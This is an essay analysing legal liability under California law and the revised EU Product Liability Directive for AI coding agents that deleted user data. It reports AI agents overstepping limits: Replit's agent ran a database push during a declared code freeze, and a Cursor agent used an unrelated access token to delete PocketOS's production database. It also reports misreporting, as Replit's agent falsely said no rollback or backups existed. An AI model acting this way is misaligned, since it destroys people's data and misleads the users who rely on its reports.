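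Google has since tightened the product, whether or not because of this loss. In April 2026, a user on Google's developer forum described a strict mode that blocks file access outside the project. By July, according to a reply in the forum thread *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a "Sandboxed" mode required review before the agent touched anything outside folders the user trusted. Agentpedia reports that Google also labels the setting that runs commands without asking "high autonomy, high risk". The problem may persist, since another user reported in a forum post titled *CRITICAL BUG* that Antigravity had wiped a laptop's C drive on July 21, 2026.

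### The freeze at Replit

Four months before the photographer's loss, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, which promoted its tool as making vibe coding "accessible to everyone". Reports differ on how technical he was. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) first calls him a software engineer, then a tech entrepreneur who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. The Stack calls him an investor and chief executive. The description of him as an entrepreneur fits the events better, because he knew the software industry very well but behaved like a customer who depended on the agent to tell him how its own database worked.

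He had declared a "code and action freeze", and a file of standing instructions required the agent to get explicit permission before making changes and to show him every proposed change first. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. A command with that name usually changes a database to match the structure defined in the code, and it can delete tables to do so. This one wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

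The freeze was only a text instruction to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit also used a single database for previews, testing and the live app, so a command meant for development could reach live data.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent falsely replied that a rollback was impossible and that there were no backups. He restored the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. The app was a demonstration, and Lemkin estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work. Replit promised to compensate him.

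Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Within days the company began separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Lemkin had tried to impose roughly the same restriction by typing instructions to the agent.

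### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was the most expert of the three users. On April 24, 2026, his company was running Cursor, a coding tool for programmers, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The company had written explicit safety rules into the project.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a problem with login credentials. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent found an access token, a digital key, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups stored beside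 it. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings.

Cursor's documentation had described guardrails that could stop commands likely to "alter or destroy production environments". Railway had gone further in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, where Abdelwahab told customers that accidental deletion "isn't a skill issue" but the fault of their tools, and that Railway gave them a 48-hour grace period.

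The grace period applied to deletions made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the interface that programs use took effect at once. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key gave access to everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower keys. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that it did, but conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

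At first, Crane worked from a three-month-old backup. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the recovery at two days. Both can be right, since Crane and the chief executive took most of the two days to connect.

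Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs and promised to make the choice of keys clearer. By August, Cursor's *Run Modes* recommended a setting that runs known-safe commands, confines others to a sandbox where possible and uses an automated check to review the rest. Crane doesn't mention which approval setting PocketOS had chosen, a fact Cursor's lawyers would want to establish in any lawsuit.

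All three agents wrote admissions of fault afterwards, but these are poor evidence, and a court would learn more from the log of commands. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such a system generates text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether a backup existed, which could be checked.

### The photographer's case in California

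The real photographer would sue under European rules, and users in the European Economic Area contract with Google's Irish company. But suppose the same thing had happened to a photographer in California, whose law governs Google's US terms, and the court treated Antigravity as a product, as Judge Conway did with the Character.AI app. The fact that Antigravity is free would probably not be an obstacle, because section 20 of the Restatement Third also covers companies that provide a product free as a step towards selling it.

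The consumer-expectations test for design defects suits him well. People don't need an expert to see that clearing one app's temporary files shouldn't delete a drive full of photographs. He also has a stronger claim than the user who lost the lease in the earlier example, because that user approved the deletion, while he did not expect his. Google would argue that anyone who lets a program run commands without asking must expect some bad ones. That is fair for a broken app or a corrupted project, but much less convincing for everything else on the drive, particularly because Google had invited hobbyists to trust the product.

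Under the risk-utility test, he could propose two changes. The first is a confirmation before any irreversible deletion, even in Turbo mode. Google would object that people choose Turbo to avoid interruptions, and that an agent working overnight would sit idle until morning over some temporary file. Asking only when a command would erase a whole drive or reach outside the project would avoid most of these interruptions and delays. By Google's description, Turbo already has a list of forbidden commands, so the company could have filled in the obvious entries before release. A beginner can't be expected to do this, since it requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Google's rules for matching commands against the list also differ between types of command line.

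He would still have to show that a prompt would have saved his files, and the evidence on that is close. In Yan's study, about 65% of the novices who reviewed every action refused the unrequested deletion, which makes a refusal only somewhat more likely than not. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command in a test environment, which suggests the opposite.

The second change, confining the agent's commands to the project's folder, works even if nobody is paying attention. It would have blocked the wrong command and allowed the right one, because the cache he wanted cleared belonged to the project. It does inconvenience programmers. svenknobloch, in *[Feature Request] Allowlist for non-workspace file access in strict mode*, complained that under Antigravity's strict mode the tools for the Rust programming language failed because they keep files elsewhere on the computer.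 The same user suggested letting people approve particular extra folders. Experts could then loosen the limit and beginners would never notice it, which makes it hard to argue against, and I expect a good lawyer would lead with it.

If Google answered that it already confined the agent by default, it might hurt its own case, because the photographer could then argue that the product had malfunctioned. The answer would help Google only if he had switched the limit off.

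**Warnings.** According to Windows Central, the user pointed out that nothing during setup had suggested a backup or an isolated environment. The word "Turbo" describes speed. Even the later label, "high autonomy, high risk", doesn't mention that every file the user's account can delete is at risk. Google would reply that he would have chosen Turbo anyway, and that he evidently knew drives can fail, since he kept backups. A jury would probably decide this point, and it could hear that Google had promoted work without human intervention.

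The misuse defence should fail. Google built Turbo and put it in a menu, so choosing it is a use the company intended. The defence had more basis in the case of George McGee, the Tesla driver, who went against a manual that restricted automatic steering to highways.

**Comparative fault.** Within days of the product's release, he gave it unrestricted use of a computer that held his work. That choice counts more heavily against him here. In his favour, he had backed up most of the drive, as sensible advice would have recommended. A jury might put 40% of the blame on him, though the marketing to hobbyists is a reason for a lower figure.

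### Are files property?

Even if he wins every one of those arguments, the economic loss rule could still end the tort claim. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a truck bounced so badly that its owner couldn't use it for his haulage business. The Supreme Court of California let him recover his lost profits and payments because the maker had broken an express warranty, but said that strict liability would not have covered them. Strict liability does cover damage to the buyer's other property. The photographs were not part of Antigravity, so the question is whether deleting them counts as property damage when the drive still works.

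Courts have differed on whether to treat electronic data like physical property. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance Co.* (2003), a California appeals court held that data lost in a database crash caused by an operator's mistake was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2007), an insurance agent lost access to electronic records when the company took back the computer system that held them. New York's highest court allowed him to sue for wrongful taking, as he could have for paper records.

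Neither case settles his, because one depended on the wording of a policy and the other on a deliberate act. The New York reasoning seems the better guide. A box of negatives would plainly be property if a defective heater burned it, and it's hard to see why a photographer should lose that protection by going digital. But a judge who worries about software companies facing unlimited claims could cite the California decision. A claim for time spent rebuilding the app is weaker under either approach, since that is a financial loss.

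### A $200 ceiling

The contract is the last and probably the largest obstacle. In its US terms, Google (2026) offers its services "as is", excludes indirect losses, and limits its total liability to $200 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. For someone using a free preview, who has paid no fees, the limit is $200. In its additional terms for Antigravity, Google makes the user "solely responsible" for the actions an agent performs. These versions postdate the incident, but they would apply to a user who lost a drive today.

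The usual rule against such clauses wouldn't help the photographer much. Section 18 of the Restatement Third stops sellers from using disclaimers and caps to defeat product claims for "harm to persons", which doesn't include lost photographs. Google's terms leave its liability for gross negligence unlimited, and California courts generally refuse to enforce advance releases from such liability. Gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. The photographer could argue that failing to block the one command that erases an entire drive qualifies. Google would respond that he could have used either of two more cautious settings, and offering those settings will usually make a company's conduct look like ordinary negligence at worst.

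With invented figures, suppose that replacing the files he couldn't recover would cost $8,000 and that the jury assigns him 40% of the fault:

| Result in court | He receives |
|---|---|
| Files are property, and Google was grossly negligent | $4,800 |
| Files are property, and the cap applies | $200 |
| Files are not property, leaving a contract claim | $200 at most |

The design arguments, where the advertising helps him most, are worth $4,800 or $200 depending on a clause he probably never read.

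### Where Lemkin and PocketOS differ

Lemkin has the better design claim. He did the opposite of choosing Turbo by telling the agent to stop, and an ordinary consumer expects a freeze to prevent changes. The alternative design was also inexpensive and familiar, since programmers routinely keep test data apart from live data. Replit could have warned him that typing "freeze" had no technical effect. His main fault was believing the agent about the rollback without checking the guide, though a company that sells an agent to "everyone" can expect customers to ask the agent for help.

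He would have a strong argument about the defect but almost nothing to claim in tort, because of the kind of loss he suffered. Replit's platform hosted both the app and the database, so the company could argue that its product had damaged only itself, which is the classic case for the economic loss rule. The data was also recovered, leaving 100 hours of work, which is a financial loss.

PocketOS would have a harder time with the consumer expectations test. Ordinary people have no view on what an access key should permit, so under *Soule* the case would depend on expert evidence about risks and benefits. That evidence would favor PocketOS, because Railway had already built the safer design, a 48-hour delay, into its dashboard and could hardly call it impractical. Confining the agent to one folder might not have helped, because the data was on Railway's servers and the agent needed only a key.

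On warnings, the vendors would cite the sophisticated-user rule from *Johnson*, since programmers know not to leave powerful keys in files. Crane says he didn't know the key was powerful. Programmers don't generally know what a particular company's keys can do, and Railway has admitted that its process was unclear. Still, Computing reports that many users on X thought the customer was equally to blame. A jury would have to divide the fault among PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and perhaps Anthropic. I suspect Railway's share would be large, because its delay would have made the other mistakes harmless.

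Railway's marketing could matter more than Cursor's because a 48-hour grace period is a specific claim that a customer can test, while "can stop" promises little. Railway might argue that the claim described only its dashboard, but the *Hauter* court asked what the customer reasonably understood. However, Crane's company is a business, and courts are more willing to enforce liability caps between businesses than against consumers.

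The rental companies are in the worst position. They chose neither Cursor nor Railway and could not have prevented the deletion. Their losses were staff time and lost business, which the economic loss rule generally keeps them from recovering in tort, so they would have to rely on their contracts with PocketOS. Wilk Auslander's *Nine Seconds*, a law firm's commentary on the incident, describes the case law as sparse but says that courts have so far tended to hold the business that deploys an AI system responsible. Crane would then have to pay his customers and try to recover the money from vendors whose terms protect them.

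PocketOS lost its data despite its expertise, so these losses don't happen only because sellers recruit beginners. But recruiting beginners does change how much a seller can blame the customer. Abdelwahab acknowledges that many people now use Railway through an agent and have "a much wider range of experience" than the platform was designed for. A beginner who suffers the same loss could quote that statement to show whom the company expected to serve, as the Hauters did with the golf toy's instructions.

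### Can a later fix prove the defect?

Replit and Railway changed their products within days, and a plaintiff would want to tell the jury. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to let companies make repairs without fear that a repair will be treated as an admission of fault. A plaintiff may still use the measure for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible, but only if the company disputes that point. A well-advised company will therefore concede that a recycle bin was possible and argue about whether it was worthwhile.

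California's state courts are more generous to plaintiffs. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a carmaker had switched from an aluminium gearbox to a stronger iron one after an accident, and the Supreme Court of California let the jury hear about the change. The state's rule against such evidence covers negligence but not strict liability. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a danger in place, and risk more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

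So the choice of court could decide whether a jury hears about Antigravity's sandbox. Google's terms send disputes to the state or federal courts of Santa Clara County. Google is based there, so a Californian's suit against it would normally stay in state court, because federal courts hear state-law claims mainly when the parties come from different states. In state court, the photographer could use the sandbox to support his strict-liability claim but not a negligence claim.

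Rule 407 covers only measures that a company takes after the plaintiff's injury. Railway's dashboard delay already existed when PocketOS lost its data, so the rule would not exclude it. The person who reported losing a C drive in July 2026 could cite any changes Google had made by then. Replit had publicly separated its databases and improved its rollback four months before the photographer's loss, so he could cite those changes as evidence that the industry knew its agents might delete the wrong thing.

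### No lawsuit over a deletion so far

As of early December 2026, no user whose data an AI agent deleted is reported to have sued. Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel, but he got his data back. The closest cases concern a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A public-interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company failed to control hundreds of agents it knew were misbehaving (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported another suit over the same attack in November. The people harmed in the attack were outsiders who had not asked the agents to do anything, so neither case is likely to show how a court would treat a customer who pressed "approve" or chose Turbo.

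The lack of suits probably has more to do with money than with the strength of the claims. In all three incidents, most or all of the data survived somewhere. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also lost a year of constitutional law notes when Claude was supposed to be renumbering pages, and recovered them through Dropbox (Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Careful users have little left to sue for, while careless ones have larger losses but carry more of the blame. Few lawyers will take either kind of case for $200.

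A business with a large loss and no backup is a more likely first plaintiff. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Losing months of editing would justify a lawsuit. But a studio is an experienced customer, so a judgment in its favour might not settle what a seller owes to customers it has told they need no experience.

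## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The photographer who lost a drive full of files to Antigravity lives in Greece, so Google's US terms, with their $200 limit, don't apply to him. From 9 December 2026, EU product liability law will treat software as a product, cover the deletion of personal files and stop manufacturers from limiting that liability by contract. His case would be weakest on those three points under California law. The new law would probably still not compensate him for most of his pictures, because he used them for work.

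*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state then passes its own law. Liability is strict under both versions, and a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Numbered recitals before the binding articles explain the lawmakers' reasons and help courts interpret the articles.

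### Software as a product

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity, and lawyers then argued over whether that included downloaded programs. Article 4 of the revised directive lists software as a product. Under recital 13, software counts whether it is installed on the user's computer, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. For Europe, this answers the argument OpenAI's lawyers are making in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a "software based service". A company that puts its own name on another firm's agent also counts as a manufacturer.

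Information is still not a product, and recital 13 lists e-books, media files and mere source code as examples. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took the same view in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). A health column in an Austrian newspaper mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

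An agent that runs a delete command causes damage through its execution, as recital 13 describes for software, whereas one that only gives bad advice is closer to the newspaper.

Article 2 exempts free and open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent on a public code site therefore owes nothing under the directive when it wipes someone's drive, but a company that builds the volunteer's code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. A supplier also loses the exemption by charging a price, or by taking personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Software supplied free of charge can still be covered if the supply is commercial. Google supplied the Antigravity preview in the course of its business,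 so a preview like it would fall under the new rules.

The definition of a manufacturer also covers some customers of agent companies. Someone who has an agent build an app and then offers it commercially has developed a product and is strictly liable to its users. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who works in communications, builds tools with Claude Code and planned to test an app with outside users, argues that this liability matters more than the EU's AI Act for sole traders and small firms that build software.

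Such a person can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured user. The agent's seller can still try to cap what it owes the builder, because the ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. A beginner who believes "If you can describe it, you can build it" may become liable as a manufacturer without having the insurance a manufacturer would carry.

### Agents already on sale

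The directive's original text applied the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the old rules to products placed on it before that date, mistakenly leaving out products launched on the day itself. A correction published in May 2026 extended the new rules to products placed on the market after 8 December.

Antigravity came out in November 2025 and Cowork in January 2026. For physical goods, EU guidance treats each unit as reaching the market separately, so a toaster that leaves the factory next year falls under next year's rules even if the model is old. It is less clear how this applies to a program that runs on the company's own servers and that customers use through an account. The seller will say it placed the product on the market once, before the deadline.

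The user's best argument is that the product has changed. Under recital 40, a "substantial modification" through a software update counts as a new release. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and must create or increase a danger. An update that adds a new model and lets an agent run commands it previously only suggested looks substantial, unless the company included that plan in its first assessment. A company could therefore keep a riskier agent under the old rules by documenting its plans early, which seems an odd result that no court has yet addressed.

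### Presentation and advertising

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect" or than the law requires. According to recital 30, courts should consider what the public at large may expect, not what a particular user expected. They should also assess safety rather than fitness for use, so an agent isn't defective just because it formats a spreadsheet badly, even if the seller advertised it as effortless.

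The directive's test for defectiveness resembles California's consumer-expectations test. Claimants don't have to show a better design, though most will probably do so. Article 7 lists nine circumstances a court must consider, along with any others it thinks relevant.

Presentation has been on the list of factors for judging defectiveness since 1985, when the only others were reasonably expected use and time of release. The revised entry covers "the presentation and the characteristics of the product", including its labelling, design, packaging and instructions. Neither text mentions advertising, but German commentators on the 1985 rules generally read presentation to include it. A seller's objection that a website slogan, unlike labels and instructions, doesn't come with the product would be weak, because the listed items are only examples and, under recital 46, the product's foreseeable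 uses include whatever the manufacturer's own information describes.

In two English cases decided while the UK was in the EU, judges considered what a company had told the public. In *Richardson v LRC Products* (2000), a condom burst and the claimant became pregnant. The judge found no defect, partly because the manufacturer had never claimed that its condoms would not fail. In *Worsley v Tambrands* (2000), a woman who suffered toxic shock from a tampon no longer had the leaflet that described the symptoms. She lost because the manufacturer had instructed users on the box to read and keep the leaflet.

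Both manufacturers won, so neither case shows a slogan creating liability. But the reasoning in *Richardson* depends on the company not having claimed that its condoms never fail. Similarly, a company that says its agent "runs unattended" would find it harder to argue that everybody knows to supervise it.

The test concerns the public's expectations, so a claimant can rely on an advertisement they never saw, for example because their employer or teenage son set up the agent. This is close to the approach in the Tesla case.

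### Warnings, beginners and inattention

Warnings are part of a product's presentation, but they reduce a seller's liability less than its marketing claims increase it. According to recital 31, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The sentence in Lovable's terms about unrecoverable files would therefore do little to protect the company if the public is entitled to expect a way to undo a deletion.

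Even a very good approval prompt, like the one suggested earlier for the lost lease, might not be enough, because a court applying the directive could still ask why permanent deletion was the default. The company would reply that a prompt offering the recycle bin is a safety feature rather than just a warning, and that seems right.

Article 7 also requires courts to consider the "specific needs" of the people the product is meant for. The idea comes from the Court of Justice's *Boston Scientific* judgment (2015) on heart devices, where patients' dependence on the devices justified very high expectations of safety. Beginners are not a medically vulnerable group, but a seller that advertises "no coding experience required" shows that its product is meant for them.

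A claimant may not need that provision. Most members of the public can't program, so the ordinary expectations of an agent sold to consumers are already those of a novice, and programmers are the special group. In the earlier example of an invented company with 90,000 expert users and 10,000 novices, a confirmation step burdened the experts more than it helped the novices. A court that follows recital 30 would ask what safety the public may expect from such a product, so the company's calculation would matter less. The court could still consider the burden of the step as one of "all circumstances", but how much weight it should get is unsettled and would probably vary between countries.

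The next circumstance is reasonably foreseeable use. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to "use and misuse". The final article mentions only use, but under recital 31 this still includes misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A person who clicks "approve" on the sixtieth prompt of the evening fits that example well. Anthropic's test, in which most of the hired testers approved a dangerous command, would help show that such lapses are foreseeable.

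Article 7 also covers a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. Most agents don't retrain themselves on one user's files, but many store notes about the user, and companies replace the underlying models every few months. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Unexpected behaviour alone does not make an agent defective, even though a literal reading of the recital comes close to that, because the binding article makes learning only one circumstance among several. But the recital should defeat the defence that nobody at the company told the agent to delete anything.

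### Evidence and presumptions

The company usually holds the evidence, and in many European countries a claimant has had few ways to get it. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. An agent's user could request its command log, the company's records of how quickly people approve prompts, and any trials with beginners. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in an easily understood form, which under recital 42 can mean compiling a new document.

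Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges have to protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence in return, such as the user's settings and backups.

Article 10 then gives the claimant several shortcuts, all of which the company may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose what it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in foreseeable use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes.
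- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

According to recital 48, a person bringing a claim about an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works or how its workings make the case hard to prove.

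These rules suit some agent cases much better than others. A command that was supposed to clear temporary files but erased a drive resembles the exploding bottle. In the lost lease case, the agent asked permission to delete 38 files and then deleted them, so there was no obvious malfunction at that point. The user could argue that the malfunction came earlier, when the agent classed a signed lease as a duplicate. But the third shortcut exists for questions like how an agent decides that two files are duplicates.

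### Defences and the user's fault

Manufacturers have often argued in their defence that a defect arose after they released the product. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can update its agent overnight has that control.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This "development risk" defence depends on what anyone could have known, so the company's own ignorance is not enough. A company that launches an agent after the Replit, Antigravity and PocketOS incidents can't plausibly claim that nobody knew agents can delete the wrong data. The defence might succeed for a completely new kind of failure.

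Under Article 7, a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better product or an update later becomes available. But a judge may consider the update together with other evidence, so Google's sandbox could help show a defect.

Under Article 13, if an attacker hides instructions in a web page and a defective agent follows them, the company can't reduce what it owes the user by blaming the attacker. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault. Unlike many US states, the directive doesn't set a percentage of fault at which a user loses all compensation, and it leaves the details to national law.

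Warnings help the seller again at this stage. A clear instruction to keep backups won't cure a defect, but it makes a user who ignored it look careless. It is harder, though, to call a user negligent for leaving the agent unattended if the seller advertised on its sales page that they could.

Article 15 forbids any contract term or national law that limits or excludes the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The 1985 directive had a similar ban, but it did little for software users while it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The liability caps of $100, $200 or six months' fees in the agent companies' terms would have no effect on a claim under the revised directive, and neither would Lovable's clause that users assume all risks.

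### Whose data count

Only people can claim, so PocketOS, a company, would get nothing under the directive for its deleted database. Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes".

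The directive treats property and data differently when they are used for both work and private purposes. If a faulty desk lamp starts a fire that burns a laptop used for both invoices and family films, the owner can claim for the laptop from the lamp's manufacturer. If an agent wipes the files, the owner can't claim for any file that also had a professional use. Recital 22 excludes data used for work, "even if not exclusively so". The stated reason is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

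The claimant can recover the cost of restoring private files, but under recital 20 there is usually no material loss if a free backup exists. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property claims, so small claims are possible.

The directive does not cover financial loss by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported in October that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and noted that the directive covers harm to people and not lost money. If an agent buys the wrong shares, the loss is purely financial, because no property or data has been destroyed.

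A claimant can still recover money lost as a result of covered damage, because Article 6 extends to "all material losses" resulting from it. Suppose the tenant in the lost-lease example can't prove that the landlord agreed to return a €1,200 deposit, because the only signed copy is gone. The tenant used the lease for private purposes, so its destruction is covered, and so is the resulting loss of the deposit. The tenant would have to prove that the lease contained that promise, which may be difficult without the lease.

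### The photographer under the new rules

Suppose Google had released Antigravity after 8 December 2026, Greece had passed its law on time, and everything else had happened as it did.

Antigravity is a product, and it doesn't matter that he paid nothing. He has a strong case on defectiveness, for much the same reasons as in California, and Google's invitation to hobbyists counts as part of the product's presentation. He would first argue that this was an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. Google would answer that he had switched off the confirmations by choosing Turbo mode, but that choice was at most the kind of misuse recital 31 covers. The log shows which command erased the drive, so causation is easy to prove. Google's limit on liability has no effect.

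He then has to list what he lost. The earlier example put the cost of replacing the unrecoverable files at 8,000 and his share of the fault at 40%. With the same invented figures in euros, the result depends on what the files were for:

| Unrecoverable files | Covered loss | He receives |
|---|---|---|
| All private | €8,000 | €4,800 |
| €1,000 private, €7,000 used at least partly for work | €1,000 | €600 |
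| All used for work | €0 | €0 |

Given his profession, the second or third row most likely applies. The better reading is that a court should classify the data file by file, although Google could argue that the whole drive was a working archive. Article 6 concerns how people use the data, and a folder of holiday pictures doesn't become professional because it is on the same drive as a client's wedding photos. A holiday picture that he once put in his portfolio would be harder to classify, and the wording of recital 22 favours Google.

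Even for private files, which the directive covers, compensation may be small. Family photographs have no market price, so their material value is mainly the cost of trying to recover them. Compensation for distress depends on whether national law allows it. The directive excludes most files that do have a market value, such as photographs taken for a client.

For his work files, he could still rely on ordinary national law. Articles 2 and 6 do not affect contract and negligence claims, but he would not have the Directive's presumptions or its ban on liability limits. EU consumer law might help someone who bought an agent mainly for private use. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, software must have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect, which depend partly on the seller's advertising. The remedies are repair, a lower price or cancellation, and national law governs damages.

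### Which countries are ready

The real photographer faces a further obstacle. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client alert from late summer, listed Greece among five countries with no known public progress on their national laws. Three countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished theirs, twelve had drafts and seven were at an early stage.

Germany has since joined the first group, which now includes at least four countries. Its parliament passed the law in October, and it applies from 9 December to apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Slovakia and the Netherlands were also aiming to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, Januschewsky reported, although a public consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November.

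The delay matters because a person can't normally rely on a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out because a state missed the deadline may be able to sue the state. Neither option is attractive to someone who has lost a few hundred euros' worth of pictures. In *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), Welingelichte Kringen told Dutch readers that from 9 December they could hold the maker of an update responsible for wiping their photos. That is a fair summary for private photos and newly released software in countries where the law implementing the directive is in force.

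National laws will also differ, although Article 3 generally forbids stricter or looser rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland, which has never allowed the development-risk defence, plans to leave it out, while Germany, Sweden, Denmark and several others keep it. Finland also proposes not to make companies create new documents for disclosure, but Denmark's draft lets courts order this. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts make it easier to claim that proof is excessively difficult, and that the courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

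### The law the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover cases outside the revised directive through claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its system did. It would not have made any new kind of loss recoverable, but it would have applied to national claims for business losses, so it might have helped people like the photographer with the work files.

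The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The European Parliament argued about it again in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

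Kokalari's reply doesn't answer the point about compensation. The AI Act sets rules for companies before and after they release certain systems, and regulators enforce it with fines, but it doesn't pay someone whose files are gone. Her wider argument, that another layer of law would slow European companies down, is more serious, and those who want the proposal back have to show that it would help enough people to be worth it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a Tech Policy Press interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discusses the gaps, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to one AI product.

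### How strict is strict liability?

Several European scholars doubted that either law would do enough. Philipp Hacker, in *The European AI liability directives* (2023), called the Commission's two proposals half-hearted because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He also argued that the contrast between a fault-based law and a supposedly strict one was a fiction, and that the EU should have passed a single regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

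The first argument is hard to dismiss, because when every copy of a program is the same, asking whether its design was safe enough is much like asking whether the designers were careful enough. But the company's honest efforts are still no defence, and the user has to show only what the product did, not who at the company made a mistake. Hacker's case for a regulation looks stronger now than when he made it, given how many countries were behind on implementing the directive in the summer.

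Well before the reform, Jean-Sébastien Borghetti's *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* (2019) raised the more basic problem that courts can't easily say when an algorithm is defective. A court that compares the algorithm with a careful human may miss mistakes no human would make, while comparing it with the best algorithm available would make every other system on the market defective. Borghetti thought defectiveness was usually a poor basis for AI liability.

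The directive addresses part of Borghetti's objection. Under Article 7, a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists, and the presumption of defectiveness for obvious malfunctions makes comparison unnecessary in the clearest cases. The objection still applies to mistakes of judgment, such as misreading which of two contracts is current.

Gerhard Wagner proposed a different comparison in *Robot Liability* (2019), arguing that courts should judge an autonomous system by its overall record instead of a single accident, because a car that crashes where a human wouldn't may still crash far less often. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in 100,000 tasks, and people tidying their own folders do so once in 10,000. On these hypothetical figures, the agent has the better record, and a seller would cite it.

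Wagner's approach is sensible for the model's judgment, which nobody can make perfect. But the harm also depends on the software around the model. A recycle bin makes nearly all mistaken deletions harmless without changing how often they happen, so a low error rate doesn't justify omitting one.

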